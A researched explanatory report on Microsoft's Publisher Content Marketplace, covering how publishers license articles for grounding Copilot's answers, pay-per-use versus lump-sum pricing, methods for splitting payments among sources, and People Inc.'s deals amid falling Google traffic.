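# Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace: How News Publishers License Their Work to AI Products

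## What Microsoft announced and how far it has got

The Publisher Content Marketplace is a Microsoft platform on which publishers offer articles and archives to companies that build AI products. Publishers set the terms of use, and buyers pay to use the material when their products answer questions. Microsoft announced the marketplace on 3 February 2026 in *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web*, a post on its advertising blog. (The "agentic web" is one in which AI programs look things up and act on people's behalf.) Microsoft named seven American publishers that had helped it design the marketplace: The Associated Press, a news agency; Business Insider; Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*; Hearst Magazines; People Inc., whose titles include *People* and Investopedia; USA Today Co., the newspaper group formerly called Gannett; and Vox Media.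 The first buyer was Microsoft's own AI assistant, Copilot.

These publishers offer what Microsoft calls premium content, meaning material not freely available on the open web, such as paywalled articles and specialist archives. The category could become broad. Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet*, based on an April 2026 interview with Microsoft vice president Tim Frank, lists map data, product catalogues and health information alongside news. The seven named sellers, though, are all news or magazine companies, and Publishers Weekly noted in February that none was a book publisher.

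### Training and grounding

An AI company can use a newspaper article to train a model or to ground an answer. The marketplace is for grounding, which explains much of how it works.

Training means building an AI model by adjusting it on a very large body of text before anyone uses it. Grounding means fetching current documents when somebody asks a question and having the model base its answer on them. The trade press also calls this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

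Suppose a county school board votes on a Tuesday night to close two primary schools, and the local paper publishes the story online by Wednesday morning. That afternoon, a parent asks an AI assistant which schools are closing. A model that relies only on its training cannot have the answer, because its developer assembled the training text months before the vote. The parent may get an admission of ignorance, a guess, or last year's proposal presented as current. With grounding, the assistant first runs a search, finds Wednesday's story and adds the relevant passages to the model's input alongside the parent's question. The model then writes an answer from those passages, often with a link to the paper. This process doesn't change the model, so the assistant needs the story again when the next parent asks.

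Because a grounded answer draws on particular documents at a particular moment, the company running the assistant can record which ones it used, and a publisher can charge for each use. With training, by contrast, the developer copies the text once, and afterwards there is no practical way to measure how much one article contributed to one answer.

Some press coverage wrongly said that publishers would license their content for AI training. Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft to Launch Marketplace for Publishers to Sell Content to AI Companies*, wrote that publishers would sell their content "for use in chatbot training". That mistake is understandable, because the article appeared in September 2025, more than four months before Microsoft's post. Windows Central's *The AI web should respect quality content* had less excuse for making it in February. Microsoft had written that AI builders, its term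 for buyers, would license content "for specific grounding scenarios", and its post doesn't mention training. The Windows Central article said they would license content "to better train their products", although it correctly mentions grounded responses in Copilot a few paragraphs later.

In an interview for AdExchanger's *Microsoft To Publishers* (2026), Nikhil Kolar, the Microsoft vice president responsible for publisher products, distinguished grounding from training and said the marketplace focuses on grounding. That focus does not itself prohibit training, and whether a publisher's content can be used that way depends on its contract. But the marketplace is not a way of paying for the text that existing models were trained on.

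The emphasis has a commercial reason. American courts have yet to settle whether training on published work counts as fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission or payment. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, argues that this uncertainty has held back any market for training data, since nobody wants to build a system for buying something that a court might soon rule free to use. Answers about current events are different because AI companies need new reporting every day. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, also sees training becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

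*Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a think tank that counts Microsoft and Google among its donors, calls it a category error to price the two uses separately. It argues that a model can turn a fetched article into fluent prose only because its developer trained it on enormous amounts of earlier writing, much of it by publishers, so charging only for the fetching treats that earlier writing as free. This is a serious objection to the price publishers might accept, but it doesn't change what Microsoft has offered to buy.

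### Why publishers want payment

Publishers let search engines copy their pages because search engines sent back readers, who brought in advertising and subscriptions. Microsoft concedes in its post that this arrangement "does not translate cleanly" to a web where people get answers in a conversation. The parent in the example above has already learned which schools are closing, so they have little reason to open the newspaper's site.

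Rijo (2026) reports in *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%* that Microsoft compared how often people clicked through to publishers' sites from ordinary Bing search and from Bing Chat, its AI chat product. The click-through rate from Bing Chat was 87 to 93 per cent lower for New York Times sites, 83 to 91 per cent lower for the Daily News group of papers, and 51 to 94 per cent lower for Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology and other titles. These measurements became public in September 2026 through the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers are bringing against Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

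The publishers chose which figures to put in their brief, but the measurements are Microsoft's, and Microsoft had no motive to exaggerate them. The measurements can't be used to work out how many visits a publisher loses overall, because that depends on how many chatbot questions would otherwise have gone to a search engine. The same brief cites a Microsoft survey in which 37.2 per cent of Copilot respondents said they would otherwise have used conventional web search. So a question to Copilot quite often doesn't replace a search, and a 90 per cent fall in the click rate does not mean a 90 per cent fall in readers, though publishers still lose a large share of clicks on the searches that do move to Copilot.

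Crawlers are programs that automatically visit websites and copy their pages. A second measure is how many pages a company's crawler copies for each visitor the company sends back. The publishers cite data from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Google's crawler copied about two pages per visitor in 2015 and eighteen by June 2025. For OpenAI the number was 1,500. Cloudflare has an interest in the subject because it sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, but the gap is wide enough that a fair amount of error would not close it.

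Licensing deals have not reliably brought readers back either, so the payment has to be worthwhile without the extra visits. Brookings found that publishers with direct agreements at first had much higher click-through rates from AI products than publishers without them. By the last quarter of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, and click-through rates from AI systems in general had fallen sixfold.

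A content licence can take two main forms. Under a lump-sum licence, the AI company pays a fixed amount for access to a publisher's content over a period, however much it uses. Under pay per use, the payment depends on how often AI answers draw on the content, or how much value it adds to them. When news of the marketplace first broke, large AI companies usually paid fixed fees, as The Decoder's *Microsoft reportedly plans AI content marketplace for select publishers* noted, and Microsoft's plan stood out because it didn't follow that model.

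By the autumn of 2026, Microsoft's marketplace stood out less. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, describes the big lump-sum deals slowing down and pay per use gaining ground, with Cloudflare switching to it in July. In September, Davies and Guaglione (2026) revealed in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google has its own trial, in which it pays a publisher when it judges that the publisher's content contributed significantly to an AI answer.

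### From Monaco to the pilot

Microsoft presented the idea to a group of US publishers in September 2025, at an invitation-only summit in Monaco. One slide read "You deserve to be paid on the quality of your IP" (intellectual property). Sara Fischer and Kerry Flynn of Axios broke the story and, according to the financial news site TipRanks, described Microsoft as the first major technology company to attempt such a marketplace. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft to Compensate Publishers for Content Used by AI*, Microsoft planned a pilot with a limited set of publishers, with Copilot as the first buyer and other AI products to follow. Microsoft had not confirmed a launch date.

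Microsoft consulted publishers at length before the summit. Kolar told the AdExchanger audience that Microsoft's AI product team held some 430 meetings with publishers in 2025, and that the most common theme was powerlessness. Publishers felt that other companies had imposed search, mobile phones and social media on them, and as Kolar retold it, they said, "We don't want AI to happen to us." Kolar gave a more practical motive in Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace*, an interview from early February 2026. AI companies were negotiating with publishers one at a time, sometimes for months, and Microsoft thought this approach could never reach more than a few publishers.

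The first deals followed that autumn. People Inc., which already had agreements with OpenAI and Meta, joined what Digiday called Microsoft's "pay-per-usage AI content marketplace". Jonathan Roberts, the publisher's chief innovation officer, later said that People Inc. was the first company to sign up. The next few months were spent mostly on preparing the content. Microsoft had to bring articles into its systems, and publishers had to remove anything they had no right to resell, such as photographs licensed from others. Microsoft then tested the content in a limited set of situations in both the business and consumer versions of Copilot.

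In its announcement of 3 February 2026, Microsoft said that premium content "meaningfully improves response quality" in its own tests. Kolar also told Digiday of better results on whether users' sessions succeeded and on the number of clicks and citations. The claim is plausible, since an assistant with access to a paywalled article should do better on questions that the article answers. But neither the announcement nor Kolar gave figures, and a buyer would want to know the size of the improvement before paying.

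Two weeks later Frank told the *Wall Street Journal* that Microsoft had put $10 million into the programme, and said, "We very much intend to scale this." PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Look to Bridge AI and Publishing Worlds* covers the interview and reports that Condé Nast and The New York Times each receive tens of millions of dollars a year from AI companies. Frank did not break the $10 million down, so it is unclear how much went to publishers. Even if all of it did, the whole marketplace would at that point have been smaller than a single large licensing deal.

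In the April interview with Axios, Frank said that Microsoft was talking with other AI companies about joining as buyers. Axios wrote that more publishers and partners were signing on, but named none. In May, Roberts, a participant in the marketplace, said at AdExchanger's conference in Las Vegas that the roster had grown to eight publishers and that Microsoft's goal was to sign up the entire open web.

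### Where the marketplace stands in late 2026

On 3 February, Microsoft made an existing trial of the marketplace public and invited others to ask about joining. Several outlets reported that month that the marketplace had launched. Publishers Weekly wrote of "the launch", and Perloff and Woo, in *Amazon Discusses AI Content Marketplace With Publishers*, wrote that Microsoft had "rolled out a service connecting publishers with AI buyers". Microsoft more modestly described itself as ready to expand "at this stage of the pilot", and Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace* (2026) called the marketplace an "early-stage initiative" in its key points.

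The marketplace still appears to be in trial. On 27 October 2026 Pachal, a journalist who follows the subject closely, wrote that Google and Microsoft "are testing" pay-per-use models. This is the most recent evidence, but it is thin, since it is a passing remark with no statement from Microsoft behind it. It is consistent with the rest of the record, which contains no sign that Microsoft has declared the pilot over or opened the marketplace to everyone.

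Publishers that want to join fill in an interest form, which Microsoft linked from its February post. Joining is voluntary, and publishers can opt out later. Microsoft promises to support publishers of all sizes and says it is looking for "values-aligned partners", by which it seems to mean companies that agree AI products should respect good content. It has not said publicly how it chooses among applicants or how long they wait. Microsoft's ambition is to have no limit on a publication's size or nationality, which Windows Central reported as already the case. But in the same week Kolar told Digiday that conversations with European publishers had only just begun and that Europe might need a different contract.

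The number of publishers is uncertain too. The latest public figure is eight, but it is more than six months old and comes from an executive at one of the eight. It may not represent growth, because Microsoft named seven publishers in February "among others", so there may already have been more than seven. Not every new Microsoft deal necessarily belongs in the total. AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026) reported that the Australian group Nine Entertainment agreed in July to let Copilot show headlines, snippets and summaries from its newspapers, but it isn't clear whether the deal runs through the marketplace. Microsoft already had separate Copilot agreements with Reuters and the German publisher Axel Springer before the marketplace existed. Digiday's reporters learned that Google had approached at least dozens of publishers for its rival trial, though that doesn't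 show how many signed up.

The marketplace has two named buyers, Copilot and Yahoo, but only Copilot is certain. Microsoft said in February that it was beginning to bring Yahoo on board, while Kolar told Digiday more cautiously that Yahoo "may be" a buyer. AdExchanger reported in May that Microsoft had opened the marketplace to other AI companies, but didn't name them. Yahoo also became the first licensee of a separate collective licensing scheme in November (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). If a third buyer has joined Microsoft's marketplace, neither it nor Microsoft has said so publicly.

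Microsoft wants a standard contract that publishers can accept online without individual negotiation, but Kolar told Digiday in February that it was not finished. Microsoft had negotiated with each pilot publisher separately, and Kolar hoped to have the standard contract in place for those who came next. There has been no public word since on whether it exists. Until it does, each new publisher probably faces the same slow negotiation that Microsoft built the marketplace to avoid, which may be part of why the last known count was only eight.

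## The Copilot pilot: how content is licensed, used and paid for

For example, a magazine publisher might have a paywalled review of ten dishwashers, illustrated with an agency photograph. For the review to earn money through the marketplace, the publisher has to supply a version it can legally license, Copilot has to use it in an answer, and Microsoft has to count that use and pay for it. Microsoft has described most of these steps in general terms, and has disclosed least about the ones that determine how much the publisher receives.

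### From the archive to an answer

The publisher first removes anything it has no right to resell, such as an agency's photograph, and keeps the text. Microsoft confirmed this step in Kolar's interview with Digiday. It is not publicly known who is liable if the publisher misses a photograph.

Next, the publisher sets its terms. Microsoft has confirmed this step but has not said which terms publishers can choose. Kolar said Microsoft and the pilot publishers had to work through questions such as which uses publishers would accept, and which settings and restrictions they would want. The magazine might, for example, be happy for Copilot to summarise its verdict but not to reproduce its full table of test results. Microsoft has not disclosed whether the marketplace allows that distinction.

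It is also doubtful that publishers set the price. *New Microsoft platform lets publishers set terms for AI content use* (Chambers, 2026), an article in a magazine published with Microsoft's support, says that they do. But Microsoft promised them control only over "licensing and usage terms" in its announcement, and Kolar said Microsoft was still experimenting with the pricing model.

When somebody then asks Copilot which dishwasher to buy, Copilot retrieves the review and grounds its answer on the relevant passages. Microsoft has confirmed that Copilot did this for selected kinds of question during the pilot. It hasn't disclosed how Copilot chooses between a review that Microsoft pays for and a free one that is nearly as good, although the publisher's income depends on that choice. Nor has it published a sample answer. The closest public description is AdNews's account of the Nine deal,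 which may lie outside the marketplace. In that account, Copilot sends users to Nine's site for the full story.

Kolar said Microsoft had built "feedback loops" to tell publishers how Copilot uses their content, which confirms that the company records that use. Microsoft hasn't disclosed what counts as a use. If Copilot retrieved ten pages, drew on four and cited two, the payment would depend on which of those pages Microsoft counted. Public accounts differ on this point. Roberts of People Inc. said that a publisher is paid any time its data informs an AI tool's reasoning, AdExchanger reported, while Axios described the marketplace as paying for citations. If Roberts is right, a publisher would earn money from an answer that never mentioned it.

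Microsoft has confirmed that the marketplace gives publishers usage reports. Chambers says these cover how often AI products use the content, how it shapes their answers and where demand is highest. But Microsoft hasn't published an example, and publishers can already get some of this information without joining. Search Engine Journal notes that Bing Webmaster Tools, a Microsoft service for website owners, added data on AI citations in February 2026 and began matching search queries to the cited pages in March. In June, Microsoft made similar reports available to all users of Clarity, its website analytics tool, according to *Building a new AI economy that creates value for everyone* (2026). The marketplace's reports would be more useful than these only if they showed which uses earned money and how much, and Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether they do.

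The last step is payment. Microsoft has confirmed that publishers "will be paid on delivered value", but it has not disclosed the rates, the payment schedule or any minimum.

The publisher has no obvious way to check how many Copilot answers it should be paid for. By contrast, Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl service charges an AI company each time its crawler fetches a page, at a price the publisher sets from $0.001 upwards. Publishers can match every charge to a request in their own server logs, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*. However, a crawler that keeps a copy of the page pays only once, however many answers it later supplies. Paying for each answer solves that problem, but the publisher has to rely on Microsoft's count because it can't see the answers produced inside Copilot.

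### Individual contracts, a standard contract and existing licences

Publishers in the pilot negotiated their contracts individually, so two of them may have different rights and prices for the same kind of article. None of these contracts is public. As far as the public record shows, Microsoft has planned but not yet introduced a standard click-to-sign contract for later publishers. The plan follows the example of MSN, Microsoft's news portal, which moved from individual contracts to a click-to-sign one.

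A standard contract would help small publishers that can't afford months of legal work, but they would have to accept its terms or stay out. Microsoft says the pilot publishers helped shape its early decisions on licensing and pricing, so the eventual contract will probably reflect what companies such as Condé Nast and Hearst could accept. Local papers and specialist newsletters, which weren't among the publishers Microsoft named, may have different needs.

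Some large publishers already have licensing deals with AI companies. Kolar described a feature for them called "bring your own license", which lets the marketplace deliver content under a contract made elsewhere. If the magazine had already sold a retailer the right to use its reviews in a shopping assistant for a fixed annual fee, the two companies would keep their contract and price, and Microsoft would supply the technical connection. The publisher would not have to build a separate feed for each customer, and Microsoft could carry the content without negotiating its price.

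In February this was a plan for the marketplace, but by November Microsoft was offering a feature of the same name in Web IQ, a paid service that searches the web for other companies' AI products. According to Microsoft's *Powering frontier AI labs, trusted by enterprises*, the customer keeps its existing agreement with the publisher, the publisher authorises delivery, and licensed articles appear in the same ranked list as ordinary web pages. At first the feature covers only long-form text that has a web address, and customers have to submit a form so that Microsoft can review their source and licence.

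Web IQ may also be how the marketplace's articles reach outside buyers. Microsoft's *What's new with Web IQ* (17 November 2026) describes a Premium Content option that lets customers add "our catalogue of premium publishers" to their search results. That catalogue sounds very much like the marketplace's content, but the connection is a guess because the Web IQ product page doesn't mention the marketplace and Microsoft has not said which publishers are in the catalogue.

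### Paying for demonstrated value

Kolar described the pricing principle as "pay for demonstrated value". A user who wants last night's score can get it from any of many pages. A user about to spend a lot of money may need one particular source, and Kolar said a buyer of content might pay much more in that case. He said Microsoft hadn't settled on how to turn this into prices and that "what we launch may not be what we end up with."

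The prices and quantities in this example are invented. Over a month, Copilot uses a publisher's articles in 10,000 answers, of which 9,000 give sports scores and 1,000 give buying advice. One possible scheme pays a flat 1 cent per answer. Another pays 0.2 cents per sports answer and 10 cents per buying-advice answer.

| Answers in the month (invented) | Flat rate of 1 cent | 0.2 cents per score, 10 cents per piece of advice |
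|---|---|---|
| 9,000 scores and 1,000 pieces of buying advice | $100 | $18 + $100 = $118 |
| 10,000 scores | $100 | $20 |

The publisher with a mixture earns a little more under the second scheme, while the publisher with only scores loses four fifths of its income. The two schemes pay the same when about 8 per cent of the answers are buying advice. A consumer magazine would be well above that share, and a local paper known for its match reports would be well below it.

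Under the second scheme, someone also has to decide which answers count as buying advice. "Is this dishwasher noisy?" could come from a shopper or from someone who already owns it. If Microsoft's system classed 300 of the 1,000 advice answers as routine and paid 0.2 cents for each, the publisher would earn $88.60 instead of $118 for the same articles and readers, which is less than the flat rate would have paid. With prices this far apart, the classification matters as much as the price list, and the publisher can't see how it is done.

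Buyers also need to know roughly what they will owe, and Kolar acknowledged that pricing would have to be consistent and simple enough for them to predict it. Microsoft charges Web IQ customers $7 for 1,000 web or news searches, or 0.7 cents each. The hypothetical 10 cents for buying advice is about fourteen times the price of the search that found it. A retailer hoping to sell a dishwasher might pay that, but a company running a free chatbot that earns little from each answer probably wouldn't.

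The maximum price also depends on what else is available. Pachal argues that publishers have found buyers without gaining any say over what those buyers pay. He cites the media analyst Brian Morrissey, who suggests that most content isn't unique enough to command a price: however good an enchilada recipe is, an AI product only needs one. This objection applies more to routine news and recipes than to a review based on the magazine's own laboratory tests, because no other page has the measurements until somebody copies them.

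### Splitting one payment among several sources

Copilot will often answer the dishwasher question from more than one page. Suppose it uses the magazine's review, a shorter review on a rival site and the manufacturer's product page. If the answer earns 10 cents, Microsoft needs a rule for dividing the money. It hasn't disclosed its rule, but researchers have been working on the problem.

The easiest rule is to give every source the same share. Another is to weight the shares by how closely each page matches the question, which the search system already scores. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, tested both rules on Amazon customer reviews. They wrote two questions about each of 24 products, retrieved the eight most relevant reviews for each question and had a language model summarise them. They then compared the shares under each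 rule with a benchmark called the Shapley value. Equal shares were off by more than 150 per cent on average, and relevance-weighted shares by more than 30 per cent. Equal shares don't reflect how useful each review was, while relevance weighting scores each review separately and so pays again when a second review repeats the same information.

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. If sources are given to the AI model one at a time, each can be measured by how much it improves the answer. But a source that arrives late may add nothing because an earlier one contained the same facts. The Shapley value therefore averages each source's improvement over every possible order of arrival.

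Suppose the answer says that the recommended dishwasher is quiet and that it rarely breaks down, and each point is worth 5 cents. The magazine fully supports both points. The rival calls the machine quiet without having measured it, which counts as half support, and has nothing on breakdowns. The manufacturer's page supports neither point. On noise, if the magazine is counted first, it adds 5 cents and the rival adds nothing. If the rival is counted first, each adds 2.5 cents. Averaging the two orders gives the magazine 3.75 cents and the rival 1.25 cents. The magazine also earns the full 5 cents for reliability, for a total of 8.75 cents, while the rival gets 1.25 cents and the manufacturer gets nothing. Equal shares would have given them 3.33 cents each.

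A simpler method is to remove each source in turn and measure how much worse the answer gets. In the same example, removing the magazine lowers the answer's value by 7.5 cents and removing either of the others doesn't change it, so 2.5 cents go to nobody. The method does even worse when sources overlap completely. In an example from Ye and Yoganarasimhan, two documents have the same excellent content and together supply the whole answer. Both score about zero, because when either one is removed, the other still supplies the same content.

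The Shapley value handles that case properly, but with eight sources, the full calculation requires a language model to write and grade an answer for each of the 255 possible combinations. Doing that for every question put to Copilot would be impractical. Ye and Yoganarasimhan instead group similar documents, run the calculation on the groups and divide each group's credit equally among its members.

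*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) uses the method of the dishwasher example. A language model breaks the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, and each source's share is then calculated from those scores. The paper tests the method on questions that require facts from several documents. In one set of tests, the sources it credited closely matched those that human annotators had marked as relevant, with an overlap of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. It processed 5.4 per cent as much text as the full calculation, so a marketplace could probably afford to divide payments much more carefully than by equal shares.

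Newspapers that break stories would still have reason to complain, because the Shapley value gives equal credit to sources that contribute equally to the answer, regardless of who found the facts. A paper that spent six months on an investigation would get the same credit as a site that rewrote the story the same day. If that site split its version across three pages, and the system counted pages, it would get three quarters of the money. Counting publishers instead of pages would prevent this, but the paper and the site would still get equal credit.

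Dividing the payment is harder still because most of the web is outside the marketplace. If the rival's review is free to use, no publisher collects its 1.25 cents. Microsoft could give that money to the magazine or let the buyer keep it. It could also pay the magazine only for what its review adds to the free pages, which is 7.5 cents in this example. That rule would modestly reduce the payment for the dishwasher review, but it would pay nothing for a sports score that appears on a hundred free pages.

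### Whether premium content improves the answers

All of this assumes that licensed articles improve Copilot's answers. Ten months after saying that they do, Microsoft hasn't published figures for session success, clicks or citations, the three measures Kolar named. It does publish figures to help sell a related product, Web IQ. For example, it tells customers that 95 per cent of searches finish within about 154 milliseconds.

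Figures for those three measures would not settle the matter anyway. Citations should rise simply because an assistant has more documents worth citing. A click can mean that an answer interested the user or that it left something out. Microsoft hasn't publicly defined session success, and a user may be satisfied with a wrong answer that sounds confident. A better test would be to ask Copilot the same questions with and without the licensed articles, and have people grade the answers for accuracy without knowing which were which.

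No independent group has published a test like that, but broadcasters have tested how well Copilot handles news in general. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists assessed how Copilot, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 questions about current events. They found significant issues in 51 per cent of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The BBC had given the assistants access to its website for the test and asked them to use its articles where possible (Owen, 2025). So even when a licence gives a model access to the right article, the model can still misread it.

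The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then ran a much larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the same four assistants in 14 languages. *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, from the broadcasting trade association AIB, reports that 45 per cent of all answers had at least one significant issue. It also reports that 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers. This was more than double the rate of any other assistant, so Copilot's rate was below 38 per cent.

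Copilot was also improving. Gizmodo reported that its sourcing problems fell the most of the four between the two studies. The marketplace can hardly explain that, because the EBU published its results in October 2025, only weeks after Microsoft first showed publishers the idea. Better models or better search must account for most of the improvement.

Both studies are more than a year old, and AI models have improved a lot since, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often Copilot gets the news wrong today. Neither study compared answers with and without paid content. Microsoft's claim is weakest for questions that free pages already answer well, since there is no public evidence that a licence makes any difference to those answers.

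### How Microsoft makes money, and the conflict of interest

Microsoft plans to charge a technology fee for access to its services and take no cut of the transactions. Frank told Axios that the fee would be low because Microsoft expects a very large number of transactions. Microsoft has not disclosed the amount or whether publishers, buyers or both will pay it. In the invented example above, a marketplace that took a 20 per cent commission would keep $23.60 of the $118, while Microsoft would collect only its fee. This makes the arrangement attractive to publishers if the fee is low.

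The larger income may come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Roberts said the computing behind the answers runs on Azure, so Microsoft earns money from the same activity that pays the publisher. "That makes it not a cost for Microsoft," he said. "This is a business." In Digiday's *The case for and against publisher content marketplaces*, an unnamed publishing executive calls the rivalry between Microsoft's marketplace and Amazon's plans for one "a cloud fight". On this view, licensed content gives AI companies a reason to choose one cloud provider over another.

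The argument works for outside buyers but much less well for the pilot, in which the buyer is Copilot. When Copilot answers a question, no outside company pays Azure for the computing, so Microsoft has to cover both that and the publisher's payment from whatever Copilot earns. Roberts' description is a better fit for the marketplace Microsoft hopes to build than for the one it has been running. Kolar also told Digiday that he would love buyers to be Azure customers but that they wouldn't have to be, whereas Web IQ customers do have to be Azure customers.

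Microsoft runs the marketplace, buys from it through Copilot, and sells computing to other buyers. As the operator, it counts how often content is used and works out what those uses are worth. As a buyer, it saves money when the count is low. Its cloud business benefits when content is cheap and plentiful enough to attract customers.

Courtney Radsch, a journalism scholar, makes a broader objection in a commentary for Brookings. She says publishers are in a double bind because AI products take away their readers, which pushes them towards licensing, and the companies behind those products increasingly control the licensing too. She names Google and Microsoft as the companies doing both. Microsoft can see what every buyer uses, while each publisher sees only its own reports. Once publishers have built their systems around one company's standards, leaving becomes expensive. Radsch writes that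 this "does not require bad intent to produce bad outcomes", and compares it with online advertising, where Google ended up with an illegal monopoly.

Open Markets Institute's *A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating ‘Content Cannibalization’* makes the same case at greater length and adds that the large technology companies are crowding out licensing start-ups. It summarises a report by Radsch and Karina Montoya that draws on more than 35 interviews and consultations, so it does not provide independent support for the argument.

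Frank replied in the Axios interview, "We do not have conflicting interests about operating as a platform", arguing that Microsoft makes its money by helping its customers succeed. His argument has some merit. Without a commission, Microsoft has no direct reason to favour expensive articles over cheap ones, and it needs publishers to stay in business if it wants to sell licensed content for years. Publishers also join voluntarily and keep ownership of their work.

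But the reply covers only Microsoft's roles as operator and cloud provider. It doesn't address Copilot, where Microsoft pays less when it assigns a lower value to a publisher's article. This conflict of interest matters even if Microsoft acts honestly, because it has to make decisions on which people can reasonably disagree, such as what counts as a use, where to draw the line between a sports score and buying advice, and how to treat free sources.

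The Open Markets Institute wants governments to make companies disclose their deal terms, pricing and use of data. Microsoft could do part of this voluntarily by publishing how it defines a use and letting an outside auditor check its counts of uses. More buyers would also help, because Copilot is the only certain one and publishers can't yet compare what Microsoft pays for a dishwasher review with another buyer's price.

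## People Inc.: pay per use alongside a lump sum

People Inc. licenses its articles to both Microsoft and OpenAI, so it can compare what the two companies pay. The publisher, formerly Dotdash Meredith, owns more than 40 titles, including the recipe site Allrecipes. It hasn't published what either company pays, but its executives have to explain the business to investors every quarter. As a result, there is a better public record of its business than of privately owned sellers such as Condé Nast and Hearst.

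People Inc.'s parent company, IAC (2025), since renamed People Incorporated, announced the Microsoft deal in its quarterly results on the evening of 3 November 2025. Neil Vogel, People Inc.'s chief executive, explained it to investors the next day and said the publisher was "physically in the room with Microsoft, helping to concept this marketplace". Jonathan Roberts of People Inc. says the company was the first to join, although USA Today Co. had publicly disclosed its own deal a week before People Inc. did, according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025).

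People Inc. probably struck its deal with Meta after joining the marketplace, although AdExchanger wrote that it already had deals with OpenAI and Meta when it joined. Vogel mentioned only OpenAI and Microsoft when he described the company's AI deals in November. On IAC's next earnings call, in February 2026, finance chief Christopher Halpin called the Meta partnership new.

### Who bears the risk when use changes

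Vogel told investors that two kinds of AI deal were emerging. In Microsoft's marketplace, AI companies pay for content as they need it, which Vogel called "a la carte". Vogel described the OpenAI agreement as "kind of the all-you-can-eat deal", meaning OpenAI can use as much of People Inc.'s content as it likes. Digiday describes the OpenAI deal as a lump sum, which fits with unlimited access, but Vogel's own words confirm only the access.

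Lump-sum and pay-per-use deals divide the risk differently. In a hypothetical example, a publisher and an AI company both expect 50 million answers a year to draw on the publisher's articles. They could agree on $500,000 for the year or 1 cent per answer, and the publisher would earn the same either way if their forecast is right.

| Answers in the year (invented) | Lump sum | Pay per use at 1 cent | What the lump-sum buyer pays per answer |
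|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | $500,000 | $200,000 | 2.5 cents |
| 50 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1 cent |
| 150 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million | 0.33 cents |

If use falls to 20 million answers, a publisher on pay per use earns $300,000 less than it expected. With a lump sum, the buyer bears that loss because it has paid for access it didn't need. If use rises to 150 million, a publisher with a lump sum supplies three times as many answers for the same money, while a buyer on pay per use pays three times what it budgeted.

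The buyer also has some control over how much it uses. When every licensed article adds to the bill, the company running the assistant has a reason to prefer a free page that is nearly as good. After paying a lump sum, it can use the best article available at no extra cost. A guaranteed minimum payment would reduce the publisher's risk of earning little under pay per use, but neither Microsoft nor People Inc. has said that their contract contains one.

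In return, pay per use offers some protection against the loss of readers. If people put more of their questions to an AI assistant and visit fewer websites, the publisher's advertising income falls, but its income from the assistant rises. A lump sum doesn't adjust until the contract comes up for renewal. The protection works only if the publisher is paid for use of the same AI product that takes its readers. People Inc. blames its losses mainly on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, and Microsoft's payments for Copilot don't increase when Google shows more of these summaries.

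Holding both kinds of contract gives People Inc. some predictable income and some that can grow. But if users moved from Copilot to ChatGPT, People Inc. would lose payments from Microsoft and, if the OpenAI fee is fixed, get nothing extra from OpenAI. A lump sum also protects the publisher from low use only until the contract ends, because a buyer that hardly used the articles will offer less for the next contract.

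Vogel said People Inc. was "very happy in either model", as long as AI companies respected and paid for its content. Six months later, at an investor conference in May 2026, the company described its AI deals as either all-you-can-eat or pay-per-use and said the industry was becoming more willing to pay for premium content, according to Quartr's *J.P. Morgan 54th Annual Global Technology, Media and Communications Conference summary* (2026).

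### What the loss of Google traffic did to its position

On the call where he explained the Microsoft deal, Vogel said that Google search had supplied 54 per cent of the traffic to People Inc.'s core brands two years earlier and now supplied 24 per cent. He said that every other meaningful source of traffic had grown, which would by itself lower Google's share, but total visits also fell. Core sessions, the company's count of visits to its most important sites, were 6 per cent lower than a year before. Advertising revenue fell 3 per cent to $161 million, which Vogel attributed to fewer visits rather than lower advertising rates.

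The fall in visits has sped up since. Core sessions were down 13 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. *Open Marketplace Programmatic Revenues Grow* (Cross-Kovoor, 2026) reports a fall of 22 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) reports 26 per cent in the third. *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に* (久遠, 2026), a Japanese trade article, puts the drop in visits from Google search at 70 per cent over two years.

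A publisher that is losing advertising income needs licensing money more, and the AI companies it negotiates with know this. But it also has less to lose by refusing access. A publisher that gets more than half its visits from Google can hardly threaten to block it. By the second quarter of 2026, Google's share of People Inc.'s visits was about 21 per cent, and in July Vogel told the *Wall Street Journal* that blocking Google's crawlers entirely was "100% on the table".

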